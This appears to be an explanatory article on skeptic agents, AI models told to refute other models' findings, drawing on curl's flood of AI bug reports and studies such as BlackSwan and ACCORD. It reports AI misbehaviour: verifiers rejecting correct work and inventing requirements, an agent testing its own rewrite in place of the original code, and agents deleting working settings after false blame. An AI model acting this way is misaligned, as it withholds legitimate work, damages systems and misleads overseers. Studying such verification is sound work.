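# Skeptic agents that try to refute AI-generated findings, and how capable they need to be

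## What a skeptic agent does and how its performance is counted

A skeptic agent is an AI model that an operator instructs to refute a claim produced by another AI model. The claim may be a reported software bug, a scientific result, a proof, or an action that an automated system proposes to take. If the skeptic finds a fault that holds up, the operator drops the claim or sends it back. If it finds no fault, the operator has somewhat more reason to rely on the claim, and how much more can be calculated from a few measurable rates.

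### More findings than anyone can check

People build these checks because models now produce plausible claims faster than people can examine them. The problem is documented in unusual detail by the curl project, which makes free software for moving data across the internet. curl has many billions of installations, and the project used to pay outsiders who reported security flaws in it. During 2025, junk reports written by AI models began to far outnumber the rest. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, lead developer Daniel Stenberg (2026) showed an audience that one of them blamed a function that did not exist for a crash that did not happen. Confirmed vulnerabilities fell below 5% of submissions, according to *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026), and the project closed its bounty program on 1 February 2026.

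The invented reports then almost stopped. In April, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that 15 to 16% of reports were again real vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before AI. Reports were also arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. By October the project had received hundreds more, all with some AI involvement, and Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that they were typically accurate, though much too wordy.

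Better reports did not reduce the maintainers' workload. In September 2025 the project was receiving three or four reports a week, and each took between hours and days to assess, usually by several members of a seven-person team (Stenberg, 2025, *From suspicion to published curl CVE*). Thirteen months later Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, counted about ten new ones a day. The maintainers decided to handle all but the serious reports in public, partly in the hope that outsiders would share the work. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, described this as part of a survival strategy. Then on 5 November a scanning service run by Anthropic sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email. The maintainers confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as no bug at all, and found that the patch proposed for the last one would have created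 the vulnerability it was meant to fix (Stenberg, 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*).

Stenberg's talk also quotes a cost comparison from the security company Contrast Security. An AI scan of a program of 1.8 million lines cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Sorting them would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much, if each took an engineer half an hour. Contrast sells security products, so its figures may need discounting, but sorting would still cost far more than scanning even if the true ratio were several times smaller.

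Mathematicians faced the same imbalance on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. The average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive reasoning service, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Human refereeing of a long technical paper can take years, Melissa Lee points out in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026). Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired fourteen, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), which adds that repairs are normal at the frontier of mathematics.

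In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) argue that human attention is bound to fall behind. They also hold that a theorem becomes part of mathematics only when people have read, criticized and absorbed it. On that view, even a very good automatic check leaves the main work undone. A skeptic agent doesn't resolve this objection, but it can help decide which papers deserve attention first.

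### The roles

[INSERT CHAOS]'s *The Prover, The Skeptic, and The Judge*, an undated post by an anonymous security practitioner, gives an example that illustrates the method but is not evidence that it works. A cheap, fast model examines a website and reports that the login page is open to SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a form runs as a database command. It rates the flaw critical and attaches a script that prints "Success". The flaw may be real, but the page may have returned an error for an unrelated reason, or the script may have printed its message without checking anything. A second model replays the recorded request, fetches the same page without logging in to see whether the "leaked" content was ever protected, and looks for the most boring explanation that fits. A third model reads both sides and decides which is right.

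The report of the flaw is a *finding*, meaning an AI-generated claim that someone intends to rely on. The model that wrote it is the *generator*. A *verifier* is any model that judges whether a finding is correct, and a *skeptic* is a verifier instructed to refute the finding. The *judge* decides whether a refutation stands. It can be a model, as here, a person, or a program such as a test suite. A model's *tier* is its place in a range ordered by capability and price, and a *model family* is a set of models from one developer that share training data and methods. In the post, the skeptic is on a higher tier than the generator. This costs more per finding, and whether it improves the check is an empirical question.

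If the operator had asked the second model to improve the report instead, it would probably have tidied the script, sharpened the statement of impact and returned a more persuasive account of a flaw that may not exist. An instruction to improve a draft assumes that the draft is worth having. Agarwal, whose system for finding software defects gives its skeptics what the paper calls a "kill mandate", also distinguishes improving a finding from trying to refute it.

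A skeptic differs from a generator told to check its own work. The anonymous practitioner had tried that, with firmer instructions to report only verified flaws, but found that the instructions never had a lasting effect. One model had to both search for flaws and criticize its findings in a single train of thought, and the search tended to override the criticism.

Skeptic agents are most similar to debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. In debate, two models argue opposite sides and a human judge picks the winner. A skeptic has no position of its own to defend, and its failure to refute a finding doesn't show that the finding is right. Working systems can combine skeptics with advocates. In Agarwal's first stage, two skeptics try to refute each candidate bug and one agent argues that the bug is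 real. A candidate advances only if both skeptics fail and the advocate produces a plausible attack.

The older source is Karl Popper, who argued in a 1934 book that no number of favourable experiments can prove a theory, while a single reproducible experiment can refute one. He concluded that scientists should try hard to refute their theories. He called a theory that survives these attempts "corroborated", by which he meant only that it had passed its tests so far, not that it was probably true. Users of skeptic agents follow the same procedure, but they do take survival as a sign that a finding is probably true. There is some justification for this, because Popper was considering single theories, while a maintainer with hundreds of bug reports can count how often the ones that passed turned out to be right.

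### When checking is easier than producing

The arrangement assumes that a model can check work that it, or a model like it, might have struggled to produce. This is clearly true for some tasks. Finding the prime factors of 8,051 by trying the primes in order takes 23 divisions, while checking that they are 83 and 97 takes one multiplication, and the gap widens quickly as the numbers grow. Similarly, a proof may take years to find, but a reader can check it one step at a time, using rules to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones. The skeptic also needs to find only one broken step to invalidate a proof, and doesn't have to vouch for the rest.

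All this depends on the generator producing something that can be followed. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who found one of the OpenAI papers, a proof of a conjecture she had worked on for years, impossible to read without AI help. That proof came with a certificate in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, as did 42% of the results by Leech and colleagues' count. Such a certificate settles whether the steps are sound, but someone still has to compare the formal statement with the problem as mathematicians understood it, which is much less work than refereeing 199 pages. In software, checking has become slower, and Stenberg says that higher-quality reports take more time to assess.

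Bare facts are harder to check because they come with no certificate. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) distinguish the computational advantage of checking from a factual one. The factual advantage is that recognizing a name, for example, is easier than recalling it. They trained small open models from four families on invented facts, such as the cure for a disease that does not exist, and tested them as training went on. Two of their results favour the verifier. In every family, the models could recognize a fact before they could supply it, and when training moved on to unrelated material, recall collapsed while recognition faded slowly.

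The researchers then trained the models on changed versions of the facts. The models gave the new answer when asked for it, but when asked to verify an answer, they accepted both the old one and the new one. A skeptic that relies on memory could therefore accept a claim that is no longer true. Skeptics can also fail on obscure facts. Davidson and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash on stock index closing prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers. When little had been written about a fact, the models could neither recall the answer nor recognize it. A skeptic in that position needs a document to consult, because more effort spent on its own memory will not help.

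### Four rates

A finding *survives* a skeptic when the judge upholds no refutation of it under a rule that the operator fixed beforehand. The skeptic's *keep rate* is the share of true findings that survive, which papers usually call the true positive rate. Its *catch rate*, or true negative rate, is the share of false findings that it refutes. The *base rate* is the share of all findings, before any checking, that are true, and *precision* is the share of surviving findings that are true.

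If a skeptic with a keep rate of 0.90 and a catch rate of 0.85 reviews 100 findings, of which 20 are true, it keeps 18 of the true findings and wrongly refutes 2. It also refutes 68 of the 80 false findings. This leaves 30 findings to read instead of 100, 18 true and 12 false, so precision rises from 20% to 60%.

In general, with base rate *b*, keep rate *k* and catch rate *c*:

precision = *bk* / (*bk* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *c*))

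The same relation is easier to use as odds. Survival multiplies the odds that a finding is true by *k* / (1 − *c*), which here is 0.90 / 0.15, or 6. Odds of 20 to 80 become 120 to 80, a probability of 60%. If the multiplier is 1, the skeptic's verdicts give no information about which findings are true, however many it rejects.

Accuracy alone would make the skeptic in the example look only slightly better than a useless program. The skeptic judges 86 of the 100 findings correctly, and a program that refuted everything would get 80 right. Davidson and colleagues deal with this by subtracting the score a verifier would get by always giving the more likely answer. Reporting two separate rates is simpler, and it also shows the operator which kind of mistake the skeptic makes.

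When most findings are false, precision depends mainly on the catch rate. In the example, raising the catch rate from 0.85 to 0.95 increases precision from 60% to 82%. Raising the keep rate from 0.90 to 1 recovers the two lost true findings but increases precision only to 62.5%. Model judges tend to accept too many incorrect items. Agarwal cites a measurement by Jain and colleagues in which model judges accepted 96% of correct items and rejected fewer than 25% of incorrect ones. With those rates, precision in the example would rise from 20% to less than 25%. Telling the skeptic to refute findings is meant to raise the catch rate, but it will probably also make the skeptic reject more true findings.

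The base rate matters just as much, and it belongs to the findings, so no choice of skeptic will change it. Here is the skeptic of the example applied to base rates from the curl project:

| Findings | Base rate | Survivors per 100 findings | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| curl reports at 5% confirmed, roughly the level when the bounty closed | 5% | 4.5 true, 14.3 false | 24% |
| Anthropic's 45 reports, claim: "this is a vulnerability" | 11% | 10.0 true, 13.3 false | 43% |
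| The worked example | 20% | 18 true, 12 false | 60% |
| Anthropic's 45 reports, claim: "this is a vulnerability or a bug" | 91% | 82.0 true, 1.3 false | 98% |

Anthropic's reports appear twice because their base rate depends on what counts as a true report. Of the 45 reports, 5 were true if a report must identify a vulnerability, but 41 were true if it only has to identify something wrong with the code. By the second standard, the skeptic would reject about four true reports and three false ones, and the maintainers might well do better without it.

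Published results often give a different number, the share of findings that the skeptics rejected. Agarwal's pipeline rejected about 79% of some 171 candidate defects. That share alone doesn't show whether the pipeline can tell real defects from false ones, because a program that discarded 79% of candidates at random would have a catch rate of 0.79, a keep rate of 0.21 and a multiplier of exactly 1. The pipeline seems to have done better than that, because outsiders accepted many of the survivors. Maintainers merged fixes, and four findings received entries in the public register of vulnerabilities. Calculating the keep rate would require knowing how many of the 135 or so rejected candidates were real. At least one was real, a flaw in the colour-management library lcms2. The reviewers had unanimously rejected it before someone revived it, and it now has an entry in the register too.

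Measuring either rate requires knowing from some other source which findings in a sample are true. When Lee asked GPT-5.6 Sol about the OpenAI papers, it described at least one of the prominent results as "a serious hallucination". Without a separate check of the proof, nobody can tell whether the model caught an error or rejected a true finding.

### What survival means

A successful refutation usually produces evidence that others can check, such as an input that fails or a step that does not follow, but a failed attempt produces none. "Survived" therefore means only that this skeptic did not refute the finding with the information and tools it had. The finding may still be false, and a different or better-equipped skeptic might have refuted it in minutes.

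Agarwal's paper describes a campaign of more than 80 agents on OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Ten dedicated reviewers examined a suspected Bleichenbacher padding oracle, a flaw that lets an attacker decrypt a message without the key by using differences in how a program reacts to malformed messages. All ten, including an arbiter from a higher tier, confirmed it, but the flaw did not exist. Agreement among ten reviewers is weaker evidence than it looks when they can all make the same mistake. Another instance of the model, starting fresh, refuted the finding by compiling OpenSSL and running test cases against it.

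## Stating the claim and instructing the skeptic

The skeptic that refuted the OpenSSL finding could test whether the program reacted differently to different malformed messages. Many AI-generated findings are too vague to test. No observation would contradict "this function looks unsafe", so the statement doesn't become more credible however many skeptics fail to refute it.

### Making a finding refutable

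Suppose, to take an invented example, that a model reviews an online shop's software and reports that "the nightly import is unreliable and may be losing customer orders". The operator asks what the model saw. It answers that on 3 March the import read 10,412 orders from a file, wrote 10,398 of them to the database and reported success. This is specific enough to be wrong, and it contains three claims that can be wrong separately:

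| Claim | Observation that would refute it | Suspicions to write down before testing |
|---|---|---|
| Fourteen orders from the file are missing from the database | All 14 order numbers turn up in the database | The 14 are duplicates, which the import should drop; a later run added them; the model counted header lines as orders |
| The import lost them | Logs show the import writing the orders and another program deleting them | A clean-up job removes cancelled orders every morning |
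| Nobody received a warning | An alert for 3 March lists the missing orders | Alerts go to a system that the model could not see |

If a clean-up job deleted the orders, the import works but the orders are still gone. A skeptic that tested the original sentence as a whole might find an alert for 3 March, declare the finding refuted and hide a real data loss. Most of Anthropic's 45 reports to curl had a similar problem, because they described real bugs but called them vulnerabilities. If those reports had made "the code has a defect" and "an attacker can exploit it" separate claims, only the first would have been true.

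Numbers and the words around them also need separate checks. In *The Monday Morning Agent* (Ismay and Smith, 2026), a second agent reviews an AI analysis of a common claim about football. It checks the wording and scope of each result as well as the figures, so it can object to a sentence that misstates what correct numbers mean. In the shop example, it could be correct that 14 rows are missing but wrong to call them "14 lost orders".

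Next, the skeptic lists its suspicions before looking at any new evidence. It then tests them one at a time and records a verdict on each. Scientists who register their hypotheses before collecting data follow the same order, because anyone who has already seen the data can easily find a hypothesis that fits.

Takahara, Nishio and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Autonomous Materials Synthesis with Multimodal LLM Agents*, applied this to real experiments. Their system, SynAgent, ran an automated laboratory to find the temperature at which lithium cobalt oxide films crystallize best. Before each of 18 experiments the agent committed to a prediction, and in every second experiment it chose a temperature at which it expected to fail. Fifteen predictions held. The other three changed the agent's account of the process. It had expected good films at about 600 °C, got almost no crystalline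 order there, and concluded that the best temperature must be lower. It then tried 700 °C as a likely failure and got a well-ordered film. Later it predicted a score of 0.2 at 650 °C and measured 54.9, which led it to the campaign's best result, 61.6 at 670 °C. An agent looking only for good films would have had little reason to try 700 °C when this one did. But this was a single campaign, with no comparison run in which the agent tested only temperatures it expected to work.

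### BlackSwan and ACCORD

*Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled comparison. Its system, BlackSwan, checks actions that an AI agent is about to take. The name refers to Popper's example of a black swan refuting the claim that all swans are white.

The main experiments used AppWorld, a benchmark that simulates nine everyday apps, such as email, payments and music, and fills them with fictitious users' data. An agent receives a request and writes short pieces of code that call the apps' 457 functions. A task counts as completed only if the result passes all of the task's automatic tests, eight on average, some of which check for unwanted changes. The harder "challenge" set has 417 tasks. Requests often leave out facts that the agent has to find in the apps, and many actions, such as sending money,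 are hard to undo.

BlackSwan lets the agent read freely but holds back every piece of code that would change something. The check then has three stages:

- **Expect.** The model states what the action should accomplish, before it gathers new evidence. The statement covers only this action, so that unfinished parts of the task do not look like faults in it.
- **Suspect.** The model lists up to five specific ways in which the action could go wrong. The prompt suggests kinds of error to look for: acting on the wrong records, covering only part of a set, using a wrong value or function, overlooking something already there (such as old items in a shopping cart), and missing part of the request. Each suspicion has to name the element of the code that it concerns, and reading the apps must be able to settle it.
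- **Test.** The model investigates with code that can only read, and marks each suspicion as confirmed, dismissed or deferred. One confirmed suspicion is enough to withhold the action, and the model then writes a new version using what it has learned.

The comparison system, *ACCORD* (Jiang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), also stops each action that would change something and lets a checking agent read from the apps. However, this agent tries to confirm the action rather than refute it. It checks the conditions the action depends on, such as whether the action targets the right person and meets every constraint in the request, and approves the action if they hold. Oh and colleagues argue that a wrong action can pass every such check. For example, an agent asked to split a dinner bill may confirm the amount and the guest list on the invitation but miss a message in which one guest cancelled.

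With Qwen3.5-27B in thinking mode, in which the model reasons at length before answering, BlackSwan completed 84.7% of the challenge tasks, ACCORD completed 63.5%, and an agent that ran every action without a check completed 58.4%. The 21-point gap between BlackSwan and ACCORD probably overstates BlackSwan's advantage. ACCORD's code was not public, so Oh and colleagues rebuilt it from the paper, and they gave each system one worked example in its prompt. With three examples, their version of ACCORD reached 71.9%, and Jiang and colleagues had reported 69.8% for the original. BlackSwan's lead over those figures is still large, at 13 to 15 points.

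This lead doesn't show that looking for faults was the cause, because the systems differ in other ways. For instance, BlackSwan makes the agent read a function's documentation before calling it, and when the agent wants to finish, it has to consider which parts of the task are still undone. Oh and colleagues therefore varied two features of BlackSwan itself, with thinking off. The model looked either for ways in which the action could be wrong or for conditions that it required, and it either wrote these down before testing or formed them as it went along. The percentages of challenge tasks completed were:

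| | Written down before testing | Formed during testing |
|---|---|---|
| Looking for how the action could be wrong | 81.6 | 72.7 |
| Looking for what the action requires | 76.0 | 72.6 |

Instructing the model to refute the claim added 5.6 points when the model listed its suspicions first, but only 0.1 when it didn't, so an operator who just adds "try to refute this" to a prompt should not expect much from it. Listing suspicions first added 8.9 points when the model was looking for faults and 3.4 when it was looking for support. In the main experiment, BlackSwan's score without thinking had a standard deviation of 2.9 points over three runs, so the 8.9 is the firmest of these differences, the 5.6 is somewhat uncertain, and the 3.4 could easily be noise.

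Citing earlier work by Huang and colleagues, Oh and colleagues suggest that one reason is that a model tends to raise doubts it expects to settle easily when it raises and checks them in the same pass. Listing the doubts in advance also makes the model reach a verdict on each one, so it can't skip those that are hard to settle.

The experiment doesn't show how much a separate skeptic would add, because one model wrote the actions, raised the suspicions and tested them, using the same history throughout. The gains therefore don't depend on a second model, which helps anyone with access to only one. BlackSwan also checked actions rather than written findings. An action has an intended effect, the apps contain most of the facts needed to judge it, and the agent can try again. The reported score is the share of tasks completed after these checks and retries, which is neither a keep rate nor a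 catch rate. Someone checking bug reports or proofs can use the same procedure but would have to measure both rates themselves.

### The burden of proof

Some suspicions remain unresolved after every available test. The operator has to decide beforehand whether an unresolved suspicion blocks the finding, which puts the burden of proof on the finding, or lets it stand, which puts the burden on the skeptic.

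ACCORD puts the burden of proof on the skeptic. Under its prompt, a checking agent may reject only when an observation confirms a violation, and should "default to APPROVE" when it can't decide. Oh and colleagues describe BlackSwan as putting the burden on the action instead. Its rules don't quite do that, because a deferred suspicion doesn't block anything, and after three rewrites the agent runs the last version even if a confirmed suspicion about it remains. The two systems differ more in how much the model investigates before the lenient rule applies. On tasks that ended in failure, BlackSwan made 0.91 new reads per check and ACCORD 0.26. In 53.1% of ACCORD's failures, no check had read anything from the app where the error lay, compared with 11.3% for BlackSwan.

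This extra reading seems to have made BlackSwan's objections more informative when an agent declares its task finished. BlackSwan objected to that step in 20.7% of the tasks that failed and 2.9% of those that succeeded. ACCORD objected to it slightly more often in tasks that succeeded (4.1%) than in tasks that failed (1.8%).

The skeptic needs "uncertain" as a third verdict because otherwise it has to report its doubt as one of the other two. In the previous section's example, 18 true and 12 false findings survived. If the skeptic had marked 4 of the true ones and 6 of the false ones "uncertain", blocking those would leave 20 findings and raise precision from 60% to 70%, but the operator would lose 4 true findings. With only two verdicts, the skeptic makes this trade itself, perhaps differently each time, and nobody can see how. A third verdict lets the operator choose. An "uncertain" verdict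 should probably block an action that deletes data, but it needn't block a bug report that an engineer will read anyway, as long as the report mentions the doubt. FALCA, a method for checking findings without a stronger model, also uses three verdicts.

BlackSwan's "deferred" covers two kinds of suspicion. Some depend on what happens when the action runs, such as whether a network call will fail. Others arise because the user's words have more than one reasonable meaning. More testing won't settle the second kind, and Oh and colleagues note that the model may raise the same doubt again with each new version of the action. They propose treating a recurring suspicion as a sign that someone should ask the user.

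### Invented and trivial faults

A model required to find faults may report ones that don't exist. BlackSwan rejected 54.4% of the actions it checked, while ACCORD rejected 8.4%. Without any checks, the agent got 58.4% of the tasks entirely right, so BlackSwan probably rejected some sound actions. In AppWorld, a mistaken rejection usually leads only to one more draft. Mistakenly rejecting a bug report or a proof may mean that nobody looks at a true finding again, as nearly happened with the lcms2 flaw in Agarwal's campaign.

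When Jiang and colleagues had GPT-5-mini criticize and revise its own proposed actions without consulting the apps, its completion rate on AppWorld's normal tasks fell from 63.7% to 60.1%. The model often confidently rejected an action because of a wrong assumption about the apps.

Models also reject sound work without being told to refute it. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) gave 12 models a specification and one hardware module at a time, and asked whether the module was correct or buggy. Each of the 114 correct modules had a buggy counterpart, and simulations confirmed which was which. Eleven of the models caught at least 96.5% of the buggy modules, but they also rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones. If the finding is "this module is correct", their keep rates ranged from 41% to 98%. When they rejected correct modules, the models misapplied rules of the hardware language, objected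 to legal constructs, or added requirements about timing, reset style or coding conventions that were not in the specification.

Jain and colleagues found the opposite, that model judges accepted nearly everything. Whether a verifier accepts too much or rejects too much evidently depends on the model, the material and the prompt, so an operator can't assume either.

The wording of the request also matters, though how much is disputed. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, asked five models whether short programs met their written requirements. One prompt asked only for yes or no, another also asked for an explanation, and the fullest also asked for a corrected program if the answer was no. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated the study with six newer models and averaged the original results for comparison. The original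 models rejected 41.9% of the supposedly correct programs when asked only for a verdict and 60.7% when also asked for an explanation and a fix. With the same programs and scoring, the newer models rejected 14.9% and 20.3%.

Farrag then found that many of the "correct" programs were wrong. One of the three benchmarks never ran some of its own tests. After an audit removed programs with doubtful labels and Java versions of some tasks were added, the rejection rates were 10.6% for a verdict alone and 16.0% for the fullest prompt. Farrag then tried to break the 135 audited programs that at least one model had still rejected under the fullest prompt, using concrete inputs. At least 77 had a real defect, although some of these defects appeared only at the limits of what a numeric type can hold. Another 29 were ambiguous, and 23 showed no defect. On the corrected labels, the rates fell to 3.7% and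 5.9%.

Asking for explanations and fixes does seem to produce extra false rejections, but about 2 per 100 correct programs rather than the 19 in the original study. Farrag's search concentrated on rejected programs, so it could have missed defects in accepted ones, and the corrected rates may be slightly low. The programs were also short and self-contained. When a skeptic being tested reports a fault that looks invented, the fault may be real and the answer key may be wrong.

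### Making the skeptic support its objections

The most useful remedy is to require evidence that someone else can check. For code, this means an input on which the program fails, and for a proof, the exact step that does not follow. If the skeptic claims that the work breaks a rule, it should quote the rule. This would expose the invented requirements in Mahmud's study. BlackSwan lets the model confirm a doubt about the user's wording only if it quotes a line from the documentation or from a program's output.

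This requirement also guards against skeptics that are right by accident. A model that rejects almost everything will catch most errors, even if its reasons are wrong. Mahmud found that Llama 3.3 70B labelled 74% of the buggy modules as buggy but correctly explained the fault in only 41%. Across all 12 models, however, 94% of the correct detections named the real defect.

Asking for evidence led to extra false rejections in Farrag's study and barely improved detection. The models caught 99.0% of the buggy programs when asked for a verdict alone and 99.2% when asked for an explanation and a fix. The benefit is that someone can act on the answer. When the newer models correctly rejected a program, their proposed fix passed the tests 93.1% of the time.

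A model's proposed fix can help check its objection to a program, even when the fix is wrong. Jin and Chen propose running the original program and the model's corrected version on the same inputs. They reverse the rejection if the two always behave alike, since the objection made no practical difference, or if the corrected version fails where the original worked. In Farrag's test, this reversed 62 of 195 rejections of supposedly correct programs but raised the share of buggy programs accepted from 0.8% to 1.2%.

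The skeptic has to test the original program, though, because running a rewrite doesn't show whether the original has the reported fault. Farrag also gave 300 programs to a coding agent based on GPT-6.2 Astra that was allowed to run code. It ran commands in 171 cases, and in 168 of those it first replaced the program with its own rewrite and ran only that. All 171 cases ended in rejection.

A skeptic can't always produce a counterexample for a real fault. A race condition, in which the result depends on the timing of two processes, may cause a failure once in a million runs, and a proof may have a gap even though its theorem is true. If the skeptic were strictly required to show a failing case, it would drop such objections and catch fewer faults. Recording these objections as uncertain lets whoever acts as judge consider them.

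Trivial faults need a different remedy. For each fault, the skeptic should have to say which of the numbered claims would be false if the fault were real. If none would be, the fault is minor and shouldn't count as a refutation. Some of Farrag's programs, for example, had defects only at numerical limits. An overflow at the largest possible integer refutes the claim that a function works for every integer, but not the claim that it works for a shop's order numbers. When Farrag counted those programs as correct, the rate of false rejection under the fullest prompt rose from 5.9% to 8.7%, even though the skeptics' answers were the same.

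The skeptic must also be allowed to report no flaws. If asked for "the three most serious flaws", it will list three even if there are fewer. BlackSwan's prompt sets a maximum of five suspicions, adds that the number is not fixed, and allows an empty list. If the list is empty, the action goes ahead.

It also helps to have the skeptic give its reasons before its verdict. Mahmud tested this on three models that normally answered briefly. Putting the reason before the verdict raised accuracy by 8 points on average, while telling the models to trace the logic step by step did not help if the verdict still came first. In 15 answers, a model gave a verdict and then reasoned to the opposite conclusion. Jin and Chen's prompts asked for the verdict first, which may partly explain why asking for explanations did not help.

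For the claim that 14 orders are missing, an instruction along these lines might read:

> Try to refute the claim that 14 orders in the 3 March file are missing from the database. Before opening anything new, list up to five specific ways the claim could be false and what you would expect to see in each case. Then check each one against the original file and database. Quote the line or output that decides it, and mark the suspicion confirmed, dismissed or uncertain. List separately any fault that would leave the claim true. If no suspicion is confirmed, answer "no flaw found".

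Invented faults do further damage if the operator sends them back to the generator for repair. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, falsely blamed agents for problems in correct work. The agents had records supporting their work but couldn't access the facts that would have settled the matter. Of 14 models, the worst damaged its correct work in 60% of runs. In one case, an agent recognized that deleting a certificate setting would disable secure connections to a website, and deleted it anyway. A simple rule about evidence reduced false admissions of blame, and an automatic gate on the agents' actions cut the damage by 74%.

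A correct objection can also do harm if it is too vague. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) found that coding agents told only that "verification failed" repaired between a third and a half of their errors in one round, but also broke more things that had worked, raising the regression rate by 3 to 9 points. An operator who wants a repair should pass on the evidence along with the verdict, and hold back any objection that has no evidence.

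## What the skeptic should see and what it should be able to test

In the missing-orders example, the skeptic is told to check the original file and the database. The operator still has to decide whether to show it the generator's account of how it found the gap. Suppose the account includes the line "the file has 10,412 lines, so it holds 10,412 orders". A skeptic that reads this may notice that some lines are headers and find the mistake in seconds. Or it may accept the reasoning, count the lines, get 10,412 and confirm the finding.

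### How the generator's reasoning affects a verifier

Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, measured both effects. They had models answer factual and mathematical questions, 500 from each of four collections. Verifiers then judged the answers, either alone or together with the reasoning that had produced them. They replied "certain" if they were sure that an answer was right and "uncertain" otherwise. The table shows the results for short factual questions, converted into catch and keep rates, with "certain" counted as acceptance:

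| Generator | Verifier | Catch rate, answer only | Catch rate, with reasoning | Keep rate, answer only | Keep rate, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 50% | 14% | 84% | 96% |
| Qwen3-8B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71% | 92% | 91% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | 83% | 13% | 94% | 97% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88% | 37% | 92% | 78% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to have found real errors in the reasoning of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, but it also began to reject 44% of the correct answers. The reasoning of DeepSeek-V3.1, a much stronger generator, misled every verifier. When Claude saw only DeepSeek's answers, its acceptance multiplied the odds that an answer was right by about 8. When it also saw the reasoning, its acceptance multiplied those odds by only 1.2, so its verdict carried almost no information.

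Reasoning is more useful in mathematics, where a verifier can follow it. On school-level problems answered by DeepSeek, GPT-4o's keep rate rose from 66% to 98% when it saw the reasoning, but its catch rate fell from 77% to 27%. The catch rates are based on only 22 wrong answers.

The verifiers were partly reacting to how smoothly the reasoning read. Tu and colleagues inserted true but irrelevant sentences, such as the length of the Earth's orbit, into Qwen3-8B's reasoning. GPT-4o accepted 48.6% of the answers without these sentences, 18.4% with them at the start, and 39.2% with them at the end. *R2E-Gym* (2025) similarly reports that software verifiers that judged an agent's work without running the code relied heavily on the agent's stated thoughts, which in one example led a verifier to accept a wrong fix.

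Current skeptics may be harder to mislead. The verifiers in Tu and colleagues' study had to answer without reasoning first, could not look anything up, and were not told to refute anything. But the strongest generator's reasoning misled them the most, and generators have become much stronger since.

It is therefore safer to start by giving the skeptic the claim alone. To show it where to look, the operator can add a short list of the files, lines or documents that the claim concerns, without the argument that connects them. Proofs are an exception, because the skeptic has to check the reasoning itself. For other findings, the operator could reveal the generator's reasoning after the skeptic has recorded its verdict. This might combine the advantages of withholding the reasoning and showing it, but none of these studies tried it.

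### Fresh context

A skeptic works in a *fresh context* if its session contains the claim but not the conversation or reasoning that produced it. This matters most when the same model produces and checks the claim. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 rated the correctness of software patches it had written. When it rated them in a new conversation, a patch that passed its tests had a 99% chance of getting a higher rating than one that failed. The chance was 92% when it rated the patch later in the same conversation, and 89% when it wrote and rated the patch in a single response. Without a fresh context, the ratings of bad patches rose more than those of good ones.

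Hiding the author's identity is much less important. Telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the patch changed its average ratings by at most about half a point out of ten. The bias mostly disappeared when the researchers put another model's patch where the model's own would have been. An operator who tests a self-checking agent on stored examples of other models' work could therefore miss this bias.

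Evidence for a wider benefit is weaker than it first appeared. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 30 Korean texts, split equally among code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts. Each text contained five planted errors, 150 in all. The same model then reviewed every text three times under each of four conditions, for a total of 360 reviews. A program matched the reported faults to the planted errors and calculated F1, which combines the share of reported faults that were planted errors with the share of planted errors found.

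| What the reviewer had in front of it | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| New session, text only | 28.6% |
| Session that wrote the text | 27.1% |
| New session, text and original request | 23.8% |
| Session that wrote the text, second review | 21.7% |

The paper's first version reported that the new session with only the text beat all three alternatives by 0.52 to 0.72 standard deviations, based on the first of the three runs. Song later audited the records and found that 92% of the fault descriptions in one same-session run appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files. The descriptions might not have been genuine model output, so Song excluded that run. Over the remaining runs, reviewing in a new session clearly beat only a second review in the old session (p = 0.004). The difference from a single same-session review could easily be chance (p = 0.26).

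The new sessions may have done better than these scores suggest, because they wrote their reviews in English while the matching program looked for Korean keywords. The program also counted real faults as false alarms if nobody had planted them. Even so, the study doesn't show that a fresh context beats an ordinary self-review. Agarwal cites the first version's result in support of using fresh contexts, but that result no longer gives much support. Still, using a fresh context takes very little extra work, and Khullar and colleagues' results are reason enough to do it.

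Letting the generator answer the skeptic's questions doesn't seem to help. In *More Rounds, More Noise* (Song, 2026), one reviewer asked questions about a text, and a second reviewer received the questions either with or without the author's answers. The answers made no significant difference, and they could also distract the second reviewer. In one pilot case, three of its four new objections were about the answers rather than the text.

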